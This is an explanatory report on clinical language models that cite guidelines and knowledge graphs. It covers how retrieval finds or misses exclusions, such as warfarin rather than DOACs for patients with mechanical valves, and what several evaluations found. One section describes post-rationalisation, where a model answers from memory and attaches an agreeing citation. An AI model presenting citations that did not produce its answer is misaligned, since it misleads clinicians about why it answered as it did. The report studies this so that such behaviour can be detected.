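# Clinical Language Models That Cite Guidelines and Knowledge Graphs: Whether the Evidence Explains the Answer, and How Clinicians Rely on It

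## What a sourced clinical answer is and what it is meant to show

A sourced clinical answer is an AI system's reply to a medical question, shown with documents meant to support it, such as a paragraph from a treatment guideline or a journal article. A doctor types in a question about a patient and gets a few paragraphs of advice with links. The doctor can follow the links to check the advice. The links suggest both that the documents support the advice and that the system used them to produce it, but either claim can be true without the other.

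The best-known product of this kind is OpenEvidence, a chat service for doctors. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, its answers cite medical journals and it is free for verified US professionals. UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to, now has an AI search, and the publisher Elsevier sells a comparable product called ClinicalKey AI.

Surveys consistently show that many doctors use AI to look things up, but they differ on which tools doctors use. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, nearly 40% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. The survey covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. That figure includes general chatbots as well as medical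 products. For OpenEvidence alone, *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (Currier, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article in which the company counts more than half of US physicians as regular users. The article also cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service, which found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share using ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was ahead in a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. In that survey, 83% used ChatGPT, 36% OpenEvidence and 32% UpToDate with AI search. Geography may explain part of the gap, since OpenEvidence offers its free access to US professionals, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The ChatGPT figure may also include versions built for clinicians. A fair estimate for OpenEvidence is a third to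 a half of physicians, depending on the country, and the company's own figure is slightly above that range.

### What a guideline contains

Reviewing clinical guidelines is one of the main uses physicians reported in the EMARKETER survey. In a guideline, a committee of specialists working for a professional society or public body turns research findings into recommendations. The *2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar, Chung and colleagues, 2024) is the current US guideline on this common heart rhythm disorder and the one that matters most here. It fills 171 journal pages.

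Each recommendation in it has two grades. The class of recommendation shows how far the benefit outweighs the risk. Class 1 is the strong grade, which the American Heart Association's *Clinical Update* (2023) pairs with phrases such as "is recommended", and Class 3 is for treatments that do no good or do harm. The level of evidence, from A down to C, shows the quality of the underlying research. The two grades don't always match. Joglar and colleagues give Class 1 to managing drug interactions in patients on the newer anticoagulants, although they grade the evidence as limited.

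A recommendation also applies to a particular population, often with exclusions, and may be dangerous advice for patients outside it. Committees also revise their recommendations. The 2023 edition raised catheter ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue causing the abnormal rhythm, to Class 1 for selected patients, so an accurate summary of the previous edition is now wrong on that point. According to the preamble, guidelines should meet the needs of most patients, not all, and should not replace clinical judgement, a limit that no grade expresses.

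### What the model remembers and what a search adds

A large language model writes the answer. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It learns a great deal of medicine in the process. Whatever it can state without looking anything up is its model memory, also called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

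*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why medicine adopted retrieval instead of relying on a model's memory alone. First, guidelines and drug information change after training ends. Second, a recommendation alone is seldom enough for doctors, who need evidence they can check, and a model's memory does not include page references. A model can generate a reference from memory, but it does so by the same prediction process that produced the answer, so the reference may be wrong or may not exist.

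Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step before the model answers. Kim and colleagues describe three stages. Developers first choose the documents, split them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and ranks the passages, typically by cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector p is q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖) and reaches its maximum of 1 when the two point in the same direction. The system then adds the top-ranked passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer.

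Searching for passages with similar meaning often returns ones that don't help answer the question. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions, and only 22% were relevant, meaning they supported at least part of something a correct answer had to contain. The two models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are now old, but the 22% measures the search tool and its library, so a better answering model would not by itself have raised it.

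Some systems search a knowledge graph instead of text, or search both. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, for example "dabigatran, contraindicated in, mechanical heart valve". The search can follow these relations from a patient's conditions to the drugs they rule out. An entry is harder to misread than a paragraph, but it usually leaves out the paragraph's qualifications, and the search cannot find a fact that nobody entered.

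Neither kind of search guarantees that the retrieved material supports what the model writes. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review from Capital Medical University in Beijing, makes this point and covers 157 studies of such systems in health care, 27 of which used graphs. Forty-one of the 157 studies tested whether answers were grounded in the evidence, and only 17 evaluated a system in or near real clinical work.

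### An anticoagulant for a patient with a mechanical valve

One example will serve throughout. A patient has atrial fibrillation and a mechanical heart valve, and the doctor asks which anticoagulant to prescribe.

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly and clots can form there. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants lower that risk. The old standard is warfarin, a vitamin K antagonist, which needs regular blood tests and interacts with many foods and drugs. The newer direct oral anticoagulants, or DOACs (apixaban, dabigatran, edoxaban and rivaroxaban), don't need this routine testing. In a meta-analysis that Joglar and colleagues cite, patients on DOACs had a 19% lower risk of stroke and a 52% lower risk of bleeding inside the skull than patients on warfarin. A DOAC is therefore the better choice for most people with atrial fibrillation.

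A DOAC is the wrong choice for this patient. The large DOAC trials excluded people with mechanical valves, and Joglar and colleagues note that such patients may do worse on these drugs. They keep warfarin as the first-line treatment. The *2020 ACC/AHA Guideline for the Management of Patients With Valvular Heart Disease* also recommends a vitamin K antagonist. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC), in its summary of its 2025 valve guideline, recommends a lifelong vitamin K antagonist and advises against DOACs.

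The medicine is settled, but the exclusion appears in different places in the guideline. In the main US recommendation, it is in the same sentence as the preference for DOACs, so any passage that contains the whole sentence contains the exclusion. Some 20 pages later, Joglar and colleagues recommend warfarin or, preferably, a DOAC for patients with atrial fibrillation and stage 3 kidney disease, without mentioning valves in that sentence. If the patient in the example also has moderate kidney disease, this passage will look like an excellent match. Elsewhere, the guideline sets a target range for warfarin blood tests and excludes mechanical valves only in a footnote to the table, which careless splitting of the text could cut off.

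The British guideline, NICE's *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), goes further in this direction. NICE issues guidance for the health service in England, and its recommendation 1.6.3 is to offer a DOAC to people with atrial fibrillation and a score of 2 or more on CHA2DS2-VASc, a scale that adds up risk factors for stroke such as age and diabetes. The recommendation has no exclusion for heart valve problems. It requires use in line with separate appraisals of each drug, and a neighbouring recommendation refers prescribers to the national formulary for contraindications. An earlier version of NICE's web page printed the text of those appraisals, including their restriction to "non-valvular" atrial fibrillation, a few paragraphs further down. According to NICE's *Update information* (2021), NICE replaced that text with links in March 2025. NICE lists this as a minor change, which it is for a doctor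 who follows the links, but a search tool that holds only the guideline can no longer retrieve the restriction.

PrescQIPP's briefing *Anticoagulation part 1* tells British prescribers to avoid all four DOACs in patients with mechanical valves. People who summarise guidelines can also leave this exclusion unclear. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest service for doctors, had to reword its summary of an atrial fibrillation update to make clear which valve patients should stay on warfarin.

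Recommendation 1.6.3 doesn't cover the patient in the example, even though it is on topic in every way a search can easily measure. It concerns the right disease and class of drug, comes from an authoritative body, and is current.

### Support, use and reliance

When a tool shows a guideline passage beneath its answer to a doctor's question, we can ask whether the passage supports the answer, whether the model used the passage to produce the answer, and whether the doctor relies on the answer to the right degree. Discussions of "grounded" or "trustworthy" medical AI often treat these as one question, but any one of the three conditions can fail when the other two are met.

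Support fails when the tool retrieves recommendation 1.6.3 and the model answers "apixaban" because of that passage, since the passage can be true while the claim about this patient is false. The source therefore does not entail the claim. Reliance is still appropriate, because the doctor remembers the valve, rejects the advice and prescribes warfarin.

Suppose instead that the tool answers "warfarin" and cites the US guideline sentence that recommends warfarin for patients with mechanical valves. The source supports the answer, and the doctor is right to follow it. But the model produced the answer from memory and then attached a passage that agreed with it, which researchers call post-rationalisation. A citation is faithful here only if its source supports the claim and also helped to cause it. This patient is not harmed, but later ones could be, because an answer that comes from memory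 will not change when the committee revises the guideline, and the doctor cannot tell this from the citation.

A doctor can wrongly reject a tool's answer even when the tool works perfectly. Suppose the model answers "warfarin" because of the right passage, but the doctor, who has learned that DOACs have replaced warfarin, overrides it and prescribes apixaban. The more familiar failure is the opposite one, automation bias, in which a doctor accepts wrong advice without checking it enough.

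An answer can be correct even if its cited source does not support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to judge whether each source cited by a retrieval tool for skin disease supported the tool's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer correct. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The answer was wrong on about 11 of the 154 questions where the majority saw support, and right on about 25 of the other 38. Support is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof.

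Physicians tended to rely on the tool more when they thought the cited passages supported its answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support for the tool's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the impressions were not randomly assigned, so they do not establish that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The ratings also do not show whether the tool used the passages to produce its answers, since a physician can judge whether a passage supports an answer without knowing how the tool reached it.

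### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations of a model's output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

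The example shows why medical expertise doesn't help a doctor tell whether the cited sentence produced the answer. Two tools could both answer "warfarin" and cite the same US sentence, even if one drew its answer from that sentence and the other answered from memory and added the citation afterwards. The doctor sees the same words on both screens, so she must reach the same conclusion about both tools and will be wrong about one. Expertise does help in judging whether the source supports the answer, since a cardiologist will be better than a layperson at noticing that recommendation 1.6.3 doesn't fit a patient with a mechanical valve.

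Much of the medical literature uses "faithfulness" for what this report calls citation support, which obscures the difference between whether a source supports a claim and whether it influenced the model's answer. A reader can assess support by comparing the source with the claim. Testing influence requires an experiment on the model, such as removing the sentence about mechanical valves from the prompt, or reversing its meaning, and checking whether the model still answers warfarin.

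## Finding the right passage in clinical guidelines

A guideline passage can support or influence an answer only if the search finds it. Most tools follow similar steps to find passages. Later steps can rarely correct an early mistake, because the model receives only the text included in its prompt.

### Choosing and splitting the documents

Developers first choose a corpus, the set of documents to search. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe a search system for NICE guidance covering 300 of the 2,164 documents they obtained from NICE. Kim and colleagues used a far larger corpus, with 23.9 million PubMed articles, 6.5 million Wikipedia pages, 18 medical textbooks, a collection of teaching articles and 723,000 guideline passages.

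A small corpus keeps out irrelevant text, but it can also leave out something a doctor needs. Lewis and colleagues kept NICE's general and clinical guidelines and dropped its other guidance, including the technology appraisals of individual drugs. They downloaded the documents in July 2025, after NICE had replaced the appraisal text in its atrial fibrillation guideline with links. Their system should therefore be able to retrieve recommendation 1.6.3 but not the appraisals' restriction to non-valvular atrial fibrillation. Better ranking would not help, because the restriction is not in the corpus.

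The developers then split each document into passages. The 300 NICE guidelines average 9,611 words, so a single vector for a whole guideline would mix dozens of recommendations together. Lewis and colleagues first cut at the main headings. They then split any piece longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages. Other systems cut at a roughly fixed length. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which adds a summary of the patient's record to the doctor's question. Its passages overlap by about a twelfth of their length, and Kabak and colleagues warn that splitting can break tables apart.

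For the patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve, the search can return the US table of warfarin targets without the exclusion of mechanical valves if a cut separates the table from its footnote. An overlap between passages may fix this, because the footnote is next to the table. It cannot help with the recommendation that prefers a DOAC in kidney disease, because the exclusion is some 20 pages earlier. However carefully the developers cut the text, that recommendation will reach the model without the exclusion unless someone adds it or the search also finds the earlier sentence.

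Smaller passages do not always help. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, split four European heart guidelines once into passages that kept tables whole (525 passages) and once into passages that separated each recommendation (1,035 passages). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a second model checked each claim against five retrieved passages. Over three runs, the checker caught 42 of 59 confirmed errors with either set of passages. It caught 47 when the researchers limited the search to the right guideline and section, but they took the section from a label attached to each question, and a tool in a clinic would usually have to guess the section. Six of the 59 errors were correct statements applied to the wrong population, the same mistake as in the valve example.

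### Scoring and ranking the passages

A program called an embedding model produces the vectors that the system compares by cosine similarity. Lewis and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, so their cosine similarity equals the dot product, Σ qᵢpᵢ.

A high score means that a passage is on the same topic as the question, but not that its advice fits the patient. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a question about whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms of deep vein thrombosis for the past month. The matching NICE recommendation scores 0.95, although it covers only people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. This is the right passage to retrieve, and it implies that the treatment is unsuitable. But the passage would probably score about the same for a patient with ten days of symptoms, so the model still has to apply the 14-day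 limit.

Keyword search works differently. The standard method, BM25, gives a passage D a score for each question term t that it contains and adds the scores up:

score(D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)]

Here f(t, D) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length count. IDF(t), which gives rare terms more weight, equals ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1], where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the term. With 10,195 passages, a term found in five of them has a weight of about 7.5, and one found in 5,000 has a weight of about 0.7. This weighting should help with the valve question, because "mechanical" and "valve" are rare words in a general corpus and recommendation 1.6.3 contains neither.

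Many systems combine both methods. Lewis and colleagues combined them by rank. Each method adds w / (c + rank) to a passage's score, where w is the method's weight and c is a constant, so passages near the top of both lists score highest.

A reranker can then reorder the best candidates. Unlike an embedding model, which processes the question and the passage separately, a reranker processes them together and can account for how they relate. It is much slower, so developers use it only on a short list. Lewis and colleagues reranked the top 15 passages, and *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark for cases that guidelines don't cover, reranked the top 100.

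Finally, the system puts the top k passages in the prompt, usually with instructions. In the skin disease tool that Chanda and colleagues tested, the prompt contains numbered passages and instructions to answer only from them and list the ones used. The model may not follow these instructions. A larger k makes it more likely that the prompt includes the right passage, but also adds more text that could mislead the model.

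In some tools, a model judges after each search whether the passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a new query and searches again, up to some limit. The benefit depends on how good that judgement is. In the valve example, the kidney recommendation seems to answer the question completely, so a model might well accept it and stop. Checking whether the passages cover each of the patient's conditions would be safer, because it would show that none of them deals with the valve. Models haven't always been good at judging passages. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without extra training, whether individual passages contained supporting evidence, it recognised only 32% of those that experts had marked as relevant.

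Masimov and colleagues measured a related loop, in which a model rewrites the claims that the checker rejects and the checker reviews them again, up to three times. The loop ended with no objections left in 85% to 95% of cases. But the rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that remained in the final answers, so an answer can still be wrong when the loop stops.

### Measuring a search

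Suppose that four passages in the corpus bear on the valve question and that a search returns five passages in this order:

1. recommendation 1.6.3
2. the kidney recommendation
3. the main US recommendation, with its exclusion
4. a passage on how often to test patients who take warfarin
5. the European advice against DOACs for patients with mechanical valves

Suppose a search returns five passages, and only the third and fifth are among the four relevant ones. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant, here 2/5 or 40%. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returned, here 2/4 or 50%. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, here 1/3. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of this value over all the questions in a test. If the test has two more questions, and their first relevant passages are in positions 1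 and 2, the MRR is (1/3 + 1 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.61.

All of these measures depend on what the assessor counts as relevant. An assessor who accepts any passage about anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation would score precision at 100% and reciprocal rank at 1, even though the top passage leads to the wrong drug.

Recall and precision also depend on how many passages a test counts as relevant. If it counts only one per question, recall at 10 is the share of questions for which that passage is in the top ten, and precision at 10 cannot exceed 10%. A search can therefore have excellent recall and very low precision on the same test.

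### The NICE system

Lewis and colleagues tested their search on 7,901 questions. They had a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, write each question from a passage that would answer it, then checked where the search ranked that passage among all 10,195 passages.

| Search method | MRR | Source passage ranked first | Source passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.625 | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings (Voyage-3-Large) | 0.826 | 71.8% | 98.5% |
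| Both combined | 0.814 | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | not measured | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Embeddings did much better than keywords, and adding keywords to them made little difference. Reranking clearly affected which passage came first. But a question written from a passage is likely to share its vocabulary and always has an answer in the corpus. Doctors' questions often have neither advantage. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the system declines to answer when the guidelines contain nothing relevant.

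To test the answers, each model was given 70 questions with known answers and the top ten passages for each. An AI judge estimated what share of an answer's claims the guideline text supported. For OpenAI's o4-mini, this share rose from 34.8% without the retrieval system to 99.5% with it. The paper calls this faithfulness, though it measures only support. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% from memory, 88.3% with a web search limited to NICE's site and 99.1% with the retrieval system, so searching the right website worked less well than searching well-prepared passages.

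Seven clinicians from the English health service also rated the answers, scoring GPT-4.1 at 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini at 96.6%. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's as unsafe. Most were unsafe because they left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The automatic score misses these omissions because the claims that remain are still supported. An answer that recommended a DOAC on the basis of recommendation 1.6.3 could get full marks for the same reason.

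### The Yale-led evaluation

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Yale, reached a much less favourable result in November 2025. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about 200 questions: 100 from real patients and 100 long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The experts separately assessed the search, the model's choice of passages and the final answer for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval.

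Only 22% of the passages the search retrieved were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam cases). For 31% of questions, none of the top 16 passages was relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported only 33% of the "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer has to include.

The models also chose poorly from the passages the search retrieved. Of those GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama, these figures were 43% and 28%.

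Retrieval then made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers free of factual errors fell by six percentage points from 68% for GPT-4o, and by one point from 39.5% for Llama. Measured by individual statements, the drop was under two points for both models. These results are weaker evidence than the findings about the search, because the drops are small for a test of 200 questions and experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, while their agreement about the search was much better.

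Some of the errors came from the retrieved text. GPT-4o correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal until the search returned a passage with an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to the question. Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic book character Poison Ivy because the search had returned text about her. Of the must-have statements for which the search found no support, Llama covered 51% without retrieval and 45% with it, which suggests that irrelevant passages led it to omit information it could otherwise provide.

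The contrast with the NICE system is smaller than it looks. The 99.1% is recall of a single passage and the 22% is precision over 16 passages, so one system could produce both figures. The tests also defined success differently. Lewis and colleagues checked only whether the search found the passage the question was based on. Kim and colleagues checked whether it found support for every essential statement in an expert's answer. There were nearly ten such statements per question on average, and some may not have been in any document.

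The questions and the corpus differed as well. A long case description contains many details that lead the search to irrelevant passages, while a question written from a guideline section has only one subject. A search of 300 NICE guidelines also can't return passages unrelated to medicine. The quality of the search software probably explains less of the difference in results. Both teams tried the same small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It put the source passage in the top ten for 97.3% of the NICE questions, but when Kim and colleagues substituted it for their own search tool, it did not consistently improve accuracy on medical exams.

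### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues also tested two fixes. The first is evidence filtering, in which a model reads each retrieved passage and removes the irrelevant ones before the answering model sees them. They trained Llama to do this on 3,200 of the experts' judgements. After training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. The filter is useful, but it discarded 34% of the relevant passages.

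The second fix is query rewriting. The model first reasons through the question and answers it, and the system then searches with that text instead of the original question. This removes distracting details from long cases and adds medical terms to short questions. In a test on exam questions, the share of passages that the filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

Neither repair worked reliably alone, but combining them worked better. At the best setting for each exam, Llama's accuracy was 12 points higher than without retrieval on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and 8.2 points higher on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets and nothing on three easier ones, where it already scored 86% or more. These results are for multiple-choice exams, and Kim and colleagues did not have experts rate the repaired system's written answers,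 so it is unclear whether the repairs would reverse the fall in factual accuracy.

Rewriting the query also tends to confirm a mistake in the model's first answer, and exam scores don't reveal this risk. If the model first answers "apixaban" to the valve question, which is wrong, the new query will be about apixaban and will probably retrieve passages in favour of it.

### Tests in neurology and prostate screening

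Retrieval works better when the corpus closely matches the questions. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions from 13 American neurology guidelines and asked each one four times. Neurologists rated 60% of GPT-4o's answers as correct without retrieval and 87% when it could search the guidelines. The share of wrong answers, including potentially dangerous ones, fell from 12% to 4%. The corpus contained exactly the guidelines used to write the questions, which Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured this system.

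Half of the questions asked for a fact and half described a patient. GPT-4o with document retrieval answered 92% of the factual questions correctly and 82% of the patient cases. The difference was mostly smaller for models without retrieval. Masanneck and colleagues think the search is less precise for patient cases because they share fewer words with the guideline. Both types of question used the same corpus and search tool, so the result supports the idea that question type explains part of the gap between the NICE and Yale-led results.

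Tung (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing*, compared how a retrieval tool and five junior clinicians decided whether and when men in 44 fictional cases should have a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. The tool followed European or American guidelines in 95.5% of its answers, compared with 62.3% for the clinicians working from memory and 74.1% when they could look things up.

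The tool's lead is large, but it is hard to say how much comes from retrieval. Before any search, a separate step estimated each patient's life expectancy and ruled out screening for those who were too old or too ill. The evaluation also included no comparison with the same model without retrieval. When clinicians could consult references, they took an average of 28 seconds per case, only five seconds longer than when they answered from memory, so they can hardly have read much of a 239-page European guideline.

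The tool got the same two cases wrong in all five runs, and a perfect search would not have prevented either mistake. In one, the preliminary step excluded a 72-year-old man with strong risk factors. In the other, the search found a relevant European passage that gave 3.0 ng/mL as the usual PSA threshold, but the model treated the patient's PSA of 2.8 as moderately raised and recommended an unnecessary repeat test.

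### Results with newer models

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones can answer more medical questions correctly without looking anything up. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 3,200 patient scenarios generated from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that turns guidelines and other evidence into an article on each condition. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the answers, including its own, against the same articles. Its grades matched physicians' grades for 89% of a sample of 200.

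Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an acceptable plan in 83.1% of scenarios without reading any articles, and in 87.0% when it could pick one article from a list of 354 titles and read it. Allowing more than three articles added little. The model reached 96.2% when it was given the relevant section of the right article. Retrieval therefore still helps a much stronger model than GPT-4o, and a better search could help it further. However, the test favours retrieval because the scenarios and the grading both came from the articles the model searched.

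When the model could choose up to five articles, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of diagnostic ones. A doctor who asks which anticoagulant to prescribe has already identified the disease, so the right guideline is fairly easy to find, but choosing one for a patient with unexplained breathlessness requires solving much of the diagnostic problem.

Even with the right article, every model did better when given a condensed section than the full text, which covers many kinds of patients and so contains a lot of advice that does not apply. For treatment, the condensed version was a decision tree that branches by the patient's conditions and lists each drug with its contraindications. This is a promising way to deal with the valve problem because it keeps the exclusion with the recommendation instead of in another passage, but whoever builds the tree has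 to notice the exclusion. In this study, an AI model built the trees, and automated checks compared them with the source.

The choice of edition also mattered. On 630 scenarios about recently changed advice, the models averaged 70.9% from memory. Giving them the revised article raised this by 15 points, compared with 4.6 for a web search. With the superseded article, every model scored lower than it had from memory. Articles for the wrong region also lowered scores below those from memory.

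## Retrieving from medical knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph could help retrieve exclusions that appear far from the recommendation, because a search that starts from the mechanical valve can reach the exclusion wherever it appears in the guideline. How much this helps depends largely on how developers build the graph and where the search starts.

### Building the graph

Developers can assemble a graph from existing databases or have a language model extract one from text. The best-known curated source is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links synonymous terms from over 200 biomedical vocabularies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, used a version with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. In *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language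 models*, Soman, Rose and colleagues (2023) search SPOKE, a graph that combines 41 databases on subjects such as genes, drugs and diseases. It has 42 million nodes (entities) and 160 million edges (relations between them).

Databases like these record well which gene is linked to which disease, but they usually hold few of a guideline's recommendations. To capture those, developers use a language model to extract the facts in each passage as triples, meaning two entities and the relation between them. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes such a graph, with relations for indication, contraindication, monitoring and escalation. Most developers extract the graph in advance, but some systems, such as the one in *MedJudgeRAG* (2026), build a small graph from the retrieved text after the question arrives.

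Language models make many mistakes when they extract triples. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models extract about 95,000 triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Expert review and clean-up reduced these to 15,636. The team then expanded the graph to 34,672 triples by adding some from the 2024 edition that a program had scored but experts had not fully reviewed. Experts checked a sample of 1,888 triples extracted from that edition and found that 859 were wrong. The sample was not a simple random one, so this is not the error rate of the whole graph. But the team estimates that only 48% of even the triples that best fitted the graph's expected structure were correct.

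Their system keeps doubtful triples and gives each one a quality score:

Q = 0.3 × SchemaConf + 0.7 × EvidScore

SchemaConf measures how well the triple fits the expected types of entity and relation. EvidScore depends on how many models extracted the triple, how many passages contain it and whether a person has approved it. On the 1,888 checked triples, a correct triple had about a 75% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, so the score helps filter out errors but still misses many.

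### From a question to a path

Suppose a graph contains four facts that bear on the patient with atrial fibrillation and a mechanical valve:

- dabigatran, indicated for, atrial fibrillation
- dabigatran, contraindicated in, mechanical heart valve
- warfarin, indicated for, atrial fibrillation
- warfarin, indicated for, mechanical heart valve

The system first links the terms in the question to nodes in the graph. This is difficult because a doctor may write "AF" or "metal valve" instead of the name used in the graph. Some systems match identical strings and known synonyms, while others compare embeddings. Soman and colleagues compared their embedding method with one in which a language model writes a database query. On 100 questions, the embedding method retrieved the right facts 97% of the time and the database queries 75%. When they changed the names in the questions to lower case, the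 embedding method still scored 97%, but the database queries scored zero.

Next, the system searches outwards from the linked nodes. It may collect everything within one or two edges, called hops, or look for the shortest path between two nodes. In the example, two paths join the patient's conditions:

atrial fibrillation ← indicated for — dabigatran — contraindicated in → mechanical heart valve

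atrial fibrillation ← indicated for — warfarin — indicated for → mechanical heart valve

Both paths have two edges, so a shortest-path search does not favor the second. If it returns only one path, it may return the one through dabigatran. That path would still be useful to a model that takes account of the word "contraindicated", but it would not include the right drug.

The system then has to prune the results, because a single UMLS concept can have thousands of relations, as *Towards Omni-RAG* (2025) notes. Soman and colleagues keep a fact only if its cosine similarity to the question is at least 0.5 and in the top quarter of facts for that disease. Hu and colleagues rank triples by 0.4 × Q + 0.6 × relevance, where relevance is the system's confidence that it has matched an entity in the triple to the question.

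Finally, the system turns the remaining triples into sentences, such as "dabigatran is contraindicated in mechanical heart valve", and adds them to the prompt, often with their sources. Some systems also add ordinary text passages.

A mistake in the first step can undo the graph's benefit. If the system recognises "atrial fibrillation" but not "metal valve", a one-hop search returns both drugs as indicated and leaves out the contraindication. The model then has much the same misleading evidence as it would from recommendation 1.6.3.

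### KG-RAG

Soman and colleagues' system, KG-RAG, uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the diseases in a question, matches them to nodes in the SPOKE knowledge graph and collects the facts one hop away. They tested it on 306 multiple-choice questions drawn from biomedical databases. Accuracy was higher with KG-RAG than with the model alone, rising from 31% to 53% for Llama 2 13B, from 63% to 79% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 74% for GPT-4. They did not compare KG-RAG with text retrieval, so the test does not show that the graph itself was responsible for the gains.

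KG-RAG did much worse on questions about two diseases than on questions about one. In a preliminary test, Soman and colleagues measured the overlap between the items in its answers and those in the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.67 for one disease and 0.40 for two. KG-RAG also recognises only diseases. Because a mechanical valve is a device, the system would probably search from atrial fibrillation alone and miss the most important fact.

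### MedGraphRAG

*Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes MedGraphRAG, a more elaborate system that connects three graphs. The first comes from the user's documents, which were hospital records in the paper's tests. The second comes from medical papers and textbooks, and the third is UMLS. These connections link each entity in the user's documents to a source and a definition.

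To answer a question, the model tags it with categories such as symptoms and medication. It uses the tags to find the most relevant small graph, then retrieves the entities closest to the question, along with their neighbours. It drafts an answer from these entities and neighbours, then revises it using summaries of broader parts of the collection.

Wu and colleagues compared their system with text retrieval from the same documents and with GraphRAG, a general-purpose graph method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two medical exams.

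| Model and exam | No retrieval | Text retrieval | GraphRAG | MedGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 78.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4, MedMCQA | 72.6 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MedQA | 42.7 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MedMCQA | 37.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 |

MedGraphRAG raised GPT-4's score on MedQA by 13.1 points, but text retrieval alone raised it by 9.9. On the 11 tests that Wu and colleagues ran with GPT-4, GraphRAG always scored within one point of text retrieval and did slightly worse on four. MedGraphRAG beat text retrieval on all 11, by an average of 5.6 points, so its particular design seems to matter more than the use of a graph.

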